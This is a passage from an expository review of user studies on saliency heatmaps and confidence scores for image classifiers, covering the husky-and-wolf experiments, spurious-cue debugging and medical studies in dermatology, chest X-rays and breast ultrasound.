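Ribeiro and colleagues also tested highlighted words with two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One correctly classified 94.0% of the test posts but only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages, because it relied on clues such as authors' names. The other, trained on posts from which the researchers had removed many of these clues, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the worse classifier, but online workers who saw the highlighted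 words were good at choosing the better one. They did even better when a program picked a varied set of posts to explain than when the posts were picked at random. This experiment had no group without explanations either.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that people who saw Guided Grad-CAM maps rated VGG-16 as clearly more reliable than AlexNet, an older network that is in fact less reliable. With guided backpropagation maps, people rated VGG-16 as only slightly more reliable. But Bhusal and colleagues showed, using trust ratings, that cleaner maps don't always come from the more accurate network.

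### Prediction as a test of understanding

Someone who knows that a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves can predict that it will label a husky in snow as a wolf. Researchers therefore test people's understanding of a classifier by asking them to predict its output. A prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even when that output is wrong.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people predict the output for an input using an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output after a change to the input, such as moving the husky from snow to grass. Such studies are hard to run on a large scale, and according to the paper's title, language models used in place of people can bypass the explanations.

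Showing a heatmap with the image being tested can also reveal the classifier's prediction. If a heatmap only encoded the predicted label, people could predict every output without learning anything about how the classifier works. In some experiments, people therefore see heatmaps only with the examples they study beforehand.

### Heatmaps and scores varied independently

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested heatmaps and scores separately and together. They used a version of VGG-16 that reports which of 20 kinds of object are in a photograph. It gives each kind its own score between 0 and 1 and reports the object if the score is above a threshold for that kind.

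The 64 participants all had a technical background. They predicted whether the network would report a cat in seven new photographs and a horse in seven others. For each one, they could study 12 similar photographs from the training collection. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and wrongly reported it in three. One group saw these examples with only the network's results. The other three groups also saw heatmaps made by relevance propagation, bar charts of the ten highest scores, or both.

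People who saw heatmaps predicted the output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045). The bar charts had no significant effect (p = 0.169), and the effect of the heatmaps did not significantly depend on whether people also saw the bar charts (p = 0.807).

The improvement from heatmaps is less than one extra photograph out of 14. The experiment also doesn't show that heatmaps work better than scores, because an effect that just reaches significance and one that doesn't may be similar in size.

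People saw both aids only with the examples, never with the photograph they were judging. This was an unusual use of the scores. A score of 0.81 is informative about its own photograph, but it is little help in predicting whether the network will find the horse in a different one.

Participants found the network's mistakes especially hard to predict. Their predictions were right for 79.4% of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal, but for only 46.9% of those in which it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those in which it missed one, both worse than guessing. Participants expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right about only 6 of the 14 photographs.

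The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of mistake, 49.2% and 43.8%. These figures probably describe the people who saw heatmaps, since they fit that group's overall average. If so, nearly all of the improvement came from photographs that the network got wrong, which is where users most need help. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design can't support conclusions about individual types of result. They didn't fully vary the order of the photographs, and they included no photographs where the network correctly reported no animal.

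The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Parts that a heatmap can mark, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of the features listed with heatmaps and 54.6% without. People with heatmaps paid less attention to general properties such as colour and background. This could mislead them if the network also responds to the contrast or lighting of the whole picture, which a heatmap can't attribute to particular pixels.

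### When heatmaps help people predict a classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) used a similar husky-and-wolf classifier and added the control groups that the original experiment lacked. It also tested a classifier for leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape, and one that often confused two species of fox. About 240 online workers took part in each experiment, and each saw only one display.

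In each of three rounds, people studied five photographs with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs shown without heatmaps. For the huskies and wolves, half of the classifier's labels were wrong, so someone who just named the animal would do no better than chance. One control group studied the examples without heatmaps, and another saw maps that did not depend on the classifier, similar to those in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds for these groups and three of the six heatmap methods. SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient maps of many slightly altered copies of the image.

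| Display during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Classifier-independent map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points for the huskies and wolves. This is much stronger evidence than the original experiment, because here the people who saw no heatmap had the same opportunity to notice the snow. For the leaves, plain gradients and SmoothGrad each raised accuracy by about ten points. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

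Colin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the heatmaps. Methods whose marked pixels mattered most to the classifier's score were not generally more useful to people, and the complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure with the foxes either.

The similarity of the marked regions was a better explanation, as the heatmaps helped less when these regions looked more alike for the two labels. Snow and grass look very different, so knowing that the background matters is enough to work out the rule. The two fox species pose the same difficulty as the husky and the malamute, whose heatmaps may both cover the head. Three collections are too few to show that this pattern holds generally, though.

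Some people don't work out the rule even when the highlights are completely accurate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI so that they knew exactly which part of each input determined its answer. They used graphs of values over time instead of photographs so that people couldn't rely on their ability to recognise objects. Each of the 200 participants saw highlights that overlapped with the correct region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more graphs with highlights.

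Participants predicted the AI's answers less accurately when the highlights had 70% or 55% overlap than when they had 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted the answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Someone might therefore predict many of a classifier's outputs correctly and still not know why it will fail on a new kind of picture.

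### Learning from feedback

People can learn more from watching a classifier succeed and fail than from its confidence scores or heatmaps. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a network that answers questions about photographs, such as "Is it raining?", by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Some of their 280 online workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

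The researchers tested three aids: Grad-CAM maps, maps of the image regions and words that the network gave most weight, and bar charts of the network's five highest scores. Unlike Alqaraawi and colleagues, they showed some people these aids for the same images those people were judging. The bar charts showed the scores without the corresponding answers, which would have revealed the network's choice.

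None of the aids made a significant difference, whether or not people received feedback. But people who learned the network's actual result after each of 50 practice images became much better at predicting it. On new images, their accuracy was 13 percentage points higher when predicting whether the network would succeed or fail, and 30 points higher when predicting its exact answer (51% compared with 21%). They could learn, for example, that the network usually answered "no" when asked whether it was raining, whatever the photograph showed.

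The scores contained information that the bar charts did not convey. A rule based only on the top score correctly predicted success or failure 60% of the time, barely better than always predicting success, which was right 58% of the time. A small network trained on all 1,000 scores reached 81%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give these figures only for context, and the programs learned from far more examples than the people did. Still, the result suggests that a designer could use the full set of scores to warn users about likely failures, instead of expecting them to see the pattern themselves.

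*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports that people who saw explanations became better at predicting when a question-answering system would be wrong. As the title indicates, these explanations were more than plain heatmaps, which may partly account for the better result.

### Guessing the wrong label

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers a photograph and its correct label, told them that a classifier had labelled it incorrectly, and asked them to pick the classifier's label from five options. The other four options were random labels from ImageNet. Some workers also saw five heatmaps made with three methods: extremal perturbation, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

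The heatmaps made people worse at picking the classifier's label. In the first experiment, workers with heatmaps picked it 73% of the time, compared with 81% for workers without them. In the second experiment, which used the same 200 photographs for both groups and allowed nobody to take part in both, the figures were 63% with heatmaps and 73% without.

In the second experiment, accuracy was 84% without heatmaps and 66% with them when the classifier had confused two similar-looking objects. It fell from 59% to 41% when the mistake seemed to come from the background, as when the classifier labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although no curtain was visible. Only 18 photographs were of this second type. After the husky experiments, one might have expected heatmaps to help most with background mistakes.

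The difference between the tasks may explain this. With four random alternatives, workers could often find the classifier's label by asking which option looked most like the object or suited the scene. Five heatmaps, some of which blacked out much of the photograph, could easily distract them. The workers also saw many unrelated mistakes, whereas people in the husky experiments saw the same mistake repeatedly. Shen and Huang's results are a good reason not to show heatmaps to everyone who encounters an error, but don't rule out using heatmaps to look for a recurring fault.

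### Cues that nobody suspects

Snow is easy to see and name, but a person testing an unfamiliar classifier doesn't know what fault to look for. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied several kinds of fault. In one case, they put every bird in the training photographs against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy. The heatmaps correctly marked the background.

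The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw predictions with heatmaps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier, depending on the heatmap method, and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that the faulty classifier's heatmaps highlighted unexpected regions, but some still recommended it. The testers rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong.

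In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. A network trained on these images learned to use the tag to estimate bone age. The heatmaps usually marked the tag when an X-ray had one. Heatmaps for X-rays without the tag couldn't show it, and the researchers found that they did not reliably alert a tester to the network's reliance on it. The heatmaps also failed to reveal reliance on a blurred background, even in images that had one.

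Some heatmaps marked the tag even when the network didn't use it. A red patch over snow is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the snow affects the label.

The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, and the researchers warned some participants about possible misleading cues. One group saw only predictions, and another saw the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a named concept, such as stripes, affects a label. The table gives some of the median ratings.

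| Display | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps were ineffective because people didn't clearly reject the faulty classifier. This seems a little harsh, since the heatmaps apparently raised some doubt. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the sound and faulty classifiers the same median rating, whereas people with heatmaps rated the faulty one a point lower. Still, a rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop a company from selling the classifier.

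*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues after all. Its proposed score rates the methods themselves, not whether a tester would notice the fault.

### Looking at enough maps

A tester who looks at a few heatmaps may miss the images that contain the cue. If 5% of the images have a hospital tag, the chance that none of 20 randomly chosen images has one is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The tester would need 59 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one tag.

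*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the same point without these numbers. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language, and researchers use the name for classifiers that get the right answer from the wrong cue. The study describes SpRAy, a method that groups similar heatmaps from a large collection. If a few hundred heatmaps all mark the same corner, a tester can inspect that group without looking through the whole collection. Someone still has to recognise that the corner contains a hospital tag and decide whether the classifier should use it.

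### Testing a suspected cue

A tester who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular cue can test this better with the classifier's own outputs than with more heatmaps. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the label they suspected was linked to it. They added the cue and counted how often the prediction changed to that label. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and label they tested.

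For the husky classifier, the tester could choose 100 correctly labeled photographs of huskies on grass and replace the grass with snow. If 90 of the labels change to "wolf", the snow clearly affects the classifier's predictions. Confidence scores make the test more sensitive, because they can reveal an effect too small to change the label. If the score for "wolf" typically rises from 0.05 to 0.40, the label is still "husky", but snow could change it for a husky that looks slightly more like a wolf.

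The tester has to think of the snow as a possible cause before running this test. Scores for ordinary photographs can show how often the classifier fails and whether its failures tend to have low scores, but they don't identify the cause. A heatmap can suggest a cause if the cue is visible, occupies a particular part of the picture and appears in the images the tester examines.

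## Medical images, clinicians and lay people

A doctor who has to accept or reject a classifier's label for a patient's image can't stop to test the classifier on a hundred altered pictures. A patient whose harmless mole is mistaken for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, may have an unnecessary biopsy, but one whose melanoma is mistaken for a mole may die. Researchers can also use medical images to compare people who have years of training in reading them with people who have none.

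### Moles, rashes and four displays

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed photographs of skin to 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, the doctors whom patients usually see first. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. Each participant judged 12 photographs with one of four displays:

- The plain display showed the classifier's prediction and its confidence score.
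- The Grad-CAM display explained the prediction with a heatmap.
- The nearest-neighbour display showed three similar images with the predicted label.
- The written display gave a short explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

The classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers gave its label to GPT-4V and asked for the reasons behind it. GPT-4V therefore produced reasons for wrong labels as well as right ones.

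About half of the participants answered on their own, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. The others saw the advice from the start, then answered again without it. Every prediction came with a score, an explanation or both, so the experiment can't show what the score adds to the prediction alone.

### Lay people and melanoma

The lay people decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, and the classifier classified 10 of each person's 12 correctly. People's accuracy was 69.7% without advice and 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, as the 2025 preprint reports it.

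| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and score | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Grad-CAM's advantage over the plain display was less than one point. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.0 to +4.4 points, so the heatmap may have helped a little, hurt a little or made no difference.

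Each display that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This is what happens when people simply agree more often, like Clara in the earlier example. The overall gain therefore depends on how often the classifier is right. For the plain display and a classifier with accuracy $a$, the expected change in people's accuracy is

$$8.6\,a - 14.6\,(1-a)$$

With $a$ at 10/12, this gives a gain of 4.7 points, close to the measured 4.8. The gain disappears when the classifier is right 63% of the time, and at 50% it becomes a loss of 3.0 points. For Grad-CAM, the break-even point is 62% and the loss at 50% is 2.9 points. These calculations assume that people would respond to a worse classifier in the same way, although they might eventually notice its mistakes.

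Lay people would have done better still by accepting every prediction, because the AI was right 83.3% of the time, or five times as often as it was wrong. Their main problem was therefore that they followed it too little when it was right, not that they followed it too often.

Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless moles, which people mistook for cancer less often with the advice. Their accuracy on these moles rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

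### Why the written explanations were so persuasive

The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole "melanoma". GPT-4V then supplied a standard sign of melanoma: "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole was somewhat irregular, so a lay person could confirm the statement by looking and wrongly conclude that the mole was melanoma.

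Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness in diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text explanations improved people's accuracy by over ten points more than Grad-CAM heatmaps did. People apparently found even poor text convincing but got little from a poor heatmap. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was highly rated, people who saw text did about 12 points worse than people who saw Grad-CAM.

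Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the university department of the study's lead author, gives the same figures for written explanations, rounded. It focuses on patients who arrive at the clinic already convinced of a wrong diagnosis. That danger seems smaller with a heatmap, which doesn't give patients a verbal argument to repeat. But in the experiment, people who saw only a label and a number also followed wrong advice often enough to lose 14.6 points.

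### Did physicians do best without explanations?

The physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, most likely first. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash), Lyme disease, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer). The rest showed one of 30 other conditions, and autocomplete offered 445 names.

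Without advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. Advice raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 points, respectively. The table shows the estimated gains for each display, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Display | First diagnosis correct | One of three diagnoses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and score | +25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | +45.0 (35.2 to 54.8) |
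| Grad-CAM | +21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | +48.8 (39.2 to 58.4) |
| Nearest neighbours | +21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | +43.8 (33.3 to 54.3) |
| Written explanation | +17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | +36.9 (27.5 to 46.3) |

Xu and colleagues state that they found no significant difference between the displays in final performance. The plain display, which gave no explanation, produced the largest estimated gain in first diagnoses, but the intervals overlap heavily. Grad-CAM produced the largest estimated gain when the three diagnoses are counted together. Zewe, however, writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary for MIT's news service, that clinicians "performed best" when they saw only the model's prediction, without an explanation, although the plain display also included a confidence score.

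A group can also gain more from advice than another group and still finish less accurate. According to the researchers' statistical model, the physicians with the plain display were 6 to 7 points less accurate than the other groups before anyone saw advice, though this difference could be due to chance. When each group's gain is added to its starting accuracy, the nearest-neighbour group finishes two or three points ahead of the plain group for first diagnoses, and the Grad-CAM group finishes roughly level with the plain group. When all three diagnoses count, the Grad-CAM group finishes about 11 points ahead of the plain group. With only about 38 physicians per display, none of these rankings is reliable, including the one in the news summary.

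All four groups remained much less accurate than the AI. With advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right about 79% of the time on the photographs they saw. Many physicians apparently added the AI's suggestion to their list of diagnoses without putting it first.

That 79% overstates the classifier's general performance, because the researchers chose photographs on which it would do well. On their full test set, its balanced accuracy, which weights each condition equally, was only 48% for the four main conditions. A clinic using the same classifier on ordinary patients would probably see smaller gains from any of these displays.

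### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points with any display, while lay people's fell by 15 to 21 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their training instead of following wrong advice.

A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the physicians' starting accuracy was low. A physician who would have given the wrong diagnosis anyway is no less accurate after switching to the AI's wrong diagnosis. The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions in total. At their average accuracy of 11.5%, they would have diagnosed about 44 of these cases correctly on their own, or about 11 for each display.

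If lay people were initially right on 70% of the photographs that the AI got wrong, a loss of 14.6 points means they gave up about a fifth of their right answers. If physicians gave up the same proportion, their accuracy would fall from 11.5% to 9.1%, a loss of 2.4 points. That is barely larger than the observed changes, so these figures can't show whether physicians were more resistant than lay people.

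The answer format also protected physicians from wrong predictions, because they could list the AI's suggestion second or third and keep a correct diagnosis first. Lay people chose between only two labels, so anyone who followed a wrong prediction gave a wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted participants as "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. After adjusting for other differences, they found the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037).

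This comparison is fairer because both groups did the same task, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and diagnosed 11.5% of cases correctly would have a 78% chance (0.885 squared) of missing two particular cases, and so would usually count as deferential. Students could score higher on the measure simply because they know less dermatology. A better test would count how often each group replaced its own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

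The same caution applies to the finding that people who deferred most had been the least accurate beforehand. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time without advice, compared with 72.5% for the others. Some of this difference follows from how deference was defined, because skilled people are more likely to be right at least once when the AI is wrong.

### Seeing the advice first

Seeing the AI's advice first made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians, but it may have affected how they reached their answers. The share of lay people who were deferential was about 8 percentage points higher when the advice came first, though this difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians given written explanations, the share was 19 points higher.

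Columbia DBMI presents this last figure as a weak point in the physicians' resistance. But each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so 19 percentage points corresponds to three or four people. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first may still be sensible, since it records what they thought before they saw the advice, but the experiment gives little reason to think this makes a heatmap more useful than a score.

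### Chest X-rays with maps, text or both

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested AI advice without confidence scores on 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the participants saw some information about the patient and one finding that the AI suggested, such as pneumonia. They then judged whether the finding was "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

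Every participant judged 20 X-rays with each of four displays: the suggested finding alone, the finding with a Grad-CAM heatmap, the finding with a written explanation, and the finding with both. The order of the displays varied. The researchers told participants that each display came from a different AI system, although all four used the same classifier. Its suggestions were right for 70% of the X-rays.

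Averaged over all the X-rays, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between displays. When the AI was wrong, people with only written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than people with only heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. Written explanations alone also made people agree with the AI slightly more often, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays.

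The benefit of a heatmap depended on whether its quality matched the correctness of the advice. Three expert radiologists had rated this quality by how much correct medical information each explanation contained. When the two match, the quality of the explanation gives the doctor a reason to accept a correct finding or reject a wrong one. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but the poor explanations helped people notice the mistake.

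The other two combinations are misleading. In one case, the AI correctly identified aspiration, in which food or fluid has entered the lungs, but poor explanations made people doubt the finding. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and people accepted the finding because of explanations that the radiologists rated highly. In such cases, heatmaps made people 4.9 points less accurate than they were with the finding alone.

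When quality and correctness matched, the combination of heatmap and text helped most. Accuracy was 4.3 or 6.3 points higher than with the finding alone (the paper gives both figures), 4.5 points higher than with the heatmap alone and 7.1 points higher than with the text alone. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants could combine what they read with what they saw, for example by checking whether the marked region showed what the text described.

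A doctor can't choose to look only at the matched cases, because she doesn't know whether the advice is correct. Her overall gain depends on how often incorrect advice comes with a visibly bad explanation. The researchers found that explanations for wrong findings generally contained much less correct information, which is encouraging. But they chose the X-rays so that every level of explanation quality was well represented, and a hospital would see a different mixture.

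The participants' preferences were a poor guide to these results. On average, they ranked written explanations first and heatmaps last, slightly below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. People spent 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation. Heatmaps added 3.6 seconds, and text added nearly seven.

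### High and low scores for breast ultrasound

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) studied the confidence score more directly in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Their 28 participants were mostly radiologists, with some oncologists and other breast cancer care professionals. The participants classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with help from an AI that was about 81% accurate.

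The experiment had five stages of ten images, always in the same order. Participants first worked alone, then saw the AI's label, then the label with a probability for each of the three classes. In the fourth stage the display also outlined the suspected tumour, and in the fifth it distinguished areas of high and low confidence within the outline. The outlines came from a separate network that locates tumours, so unlike a Grad-CAM map, they did not show which parts of the image the classifier had used.

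The researchers classed confidence scores of 90% or more as high and lower scores as low, and compared both with the stage that showed only a label. The effects on trust and agreement are in points on a five-point scale.

| Outcome | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
| Accuracy, in percentage points | −8.7 (p = 0.675) | −1.5 (p = 0.020) |

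When scores were low, participants were more sceptical and took longer over the images. This fits the census experiment described earlier, in which people responded to the score even when it didn't improve their decisions. High scores increased trust only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant, although the abstract says that they "substantially increased trust".

According to the abstract, high scores also led to overreliance and lowered accuracy. The evidence is the 1.5-point fall in the last row, but that row looks wrong because the larger fall has a p-value of 0.675 and the much smaller one has a p-value of 0.020. This could happen if one estimate were far less precise than the other, but the two were about equally precise for trust and agreement, so two numbers in the table are probably swapped.

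If the paper swapped the two estimates, high scores went with a fall of 8.7 points, which would be much stronger evidence of overreliance than the paper claims. If it swapped the p-values, the significant fall belongs to low scores, and the evidence for overreliance disappears. The precision of the other results fits the first explanation slightly better.

Even a real fall in accuracy would not prove overreliance. To show overreliance, Rezaeian and colleagues would have to report how often participants accepted wrong predictions with high scores. The fixed order is also a problem. Participants always saw the bare label before any scores, and by the later stages they were more practised, perhaps more tired, and looking at outlines as well. Stress was significantly higher in the stage that introduced the outlines, but the fixed order makes it unclear whether the outlines caused it.

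### The medical experiments side by side

The experiments' results conflict less than their summaries suggest, because the baselines differed. The skin experiment tested whether a heatmap improved on a confidence score, while the X-ray experiment tested whether one improved on a label alone.

| Study and users | Task | Control group saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
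| Xu and colleagues, 623 lay people | Melanoma or harmless mole | Label and score | Up 8.6 points with the score, 9.5 with Grad-CAM | Down 14.6 points with the score, 15.3 with Grad-CAM |
| Xu and colleagues, 153 physicians | Open diagnosis of skin disease | Label and score | Large gains with every display | Changes of about 2 points or less |
| Kayser and colleagues, 85 doctors and students | One suggested finding on a chest X-ray | Label only | Poor heatmaps made people doubt good advice | Good heatmaps made people accept bad advice |
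| Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 professionals | Healthy, benign or malignant breast tissue | Label only | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |

The first two rows give changes from people's unaided accuracy. The X-ray experiment recorded no unaided answers, so its results compare one display with another. None of the experiments showed some people only a heatmap, some only a score and some both, which would be the clearest way to compare the two.

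### What expertise adds to a score

A confidence score is the same for every user, but the best decision also depends on how much the user knows. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "harmless mole" with a calibrated score of 0.80, and the user thinks it shows a melanoma. The score corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a harmless mole.

Suppose a classifier's label of "mole" has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1, but the user thinks the image shows a melanoma. If the user is a lay person who is right 70% of the time about both moles and melanomas, her opinion favours melanoma by 7 to 3. Assuming that her evidence is independent of the classifier's, the combined odds are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1 in favour of a mole, so the label has a 63% chance of being right. If the user is a specialist who is right 90% of the time, his opinion favours melanoma by 9 to 1. The combined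 odds are 4 to 9, and the chance that the label is right falls to 31%.

The lay person should therefore think the label is more likely right than wrong, and the specialist should think the opposite, although both see the same score and have the same first impression. Someone who knows little can often reasonably defer to the AI. But both should have the mole examined, since even by the lay person's estimate there is a 37% chance of melanoma.

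Expertise also includes knowing how common a disease is. Half of the photographs in the lay experiment showed melanomas. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on such a collection and gives "melanoma" a score of 0.80. In a group of people where only one suspicious-looking mole in 100 is a melanoma, the odds become 4 × 1/99, or about a 4% chance of melanoma. A doctor who knows her patients may realise that the score is far too high for them, but a lay person has no reason to suspect it.

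Physicians can also misjudge the strength of their own evidence. Those in the skin experiment were right far less often than the AI, yet their first diagnosis was usually wrong even with its advice. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time should give a lot of weight to a score of 0.80, but few doctors learn how accurate they are at diagnosing rare rashes from photographs alone.

### What expertise adds to a heatmap

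A heatmap requires a different kind of knowledge, because the user has to know what the marked region should look like if the label is right. Someone who doesn't know how pneumonia appears on an X-ray can see that the heatmap marks the lower left lung in red but can't tell whether this supports the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suggest that a lay person uses an explanation to form an opinion, while a physician checks the explanation against an opinion she already has.

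As with the husky and the malamute, heatmaps for "melanoma" and "harmless mole" are likely to cover the same area, so even an expert can learn little from them. Doctors tell melanomas from harmless moles by features such as asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours. On a chest X-ray, different findings often appear in different places, so a trained reader has a better chance of noticing that a heatmap marks the wrong place.

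Explanations that name these features may suit specialists better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists used an AI's predictions with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on other cases, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

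*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports a related experiment. It describes the system's explanations as precise and specific to the field, and finds that they closely matched dermatologists' own. The explanations also raised the dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. Higher trust would be a doubtful benefit by itself, but accuracy also rose by 2.8 points, which suggests that some specialists could use the explanations. Because the same people worked in both phases, practice may account for part of that gain.

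The expertise that helps seems to be knowledge of what the picture shows, not of neural networks. The machine-learning researchers who judged everyday objects with Grad-CAM did about as well as lay people, although they knew how the maps worked. A dermatologist who knows nothing about gradients can still recognise an irregular border and judge whether it is a good reason for the label.
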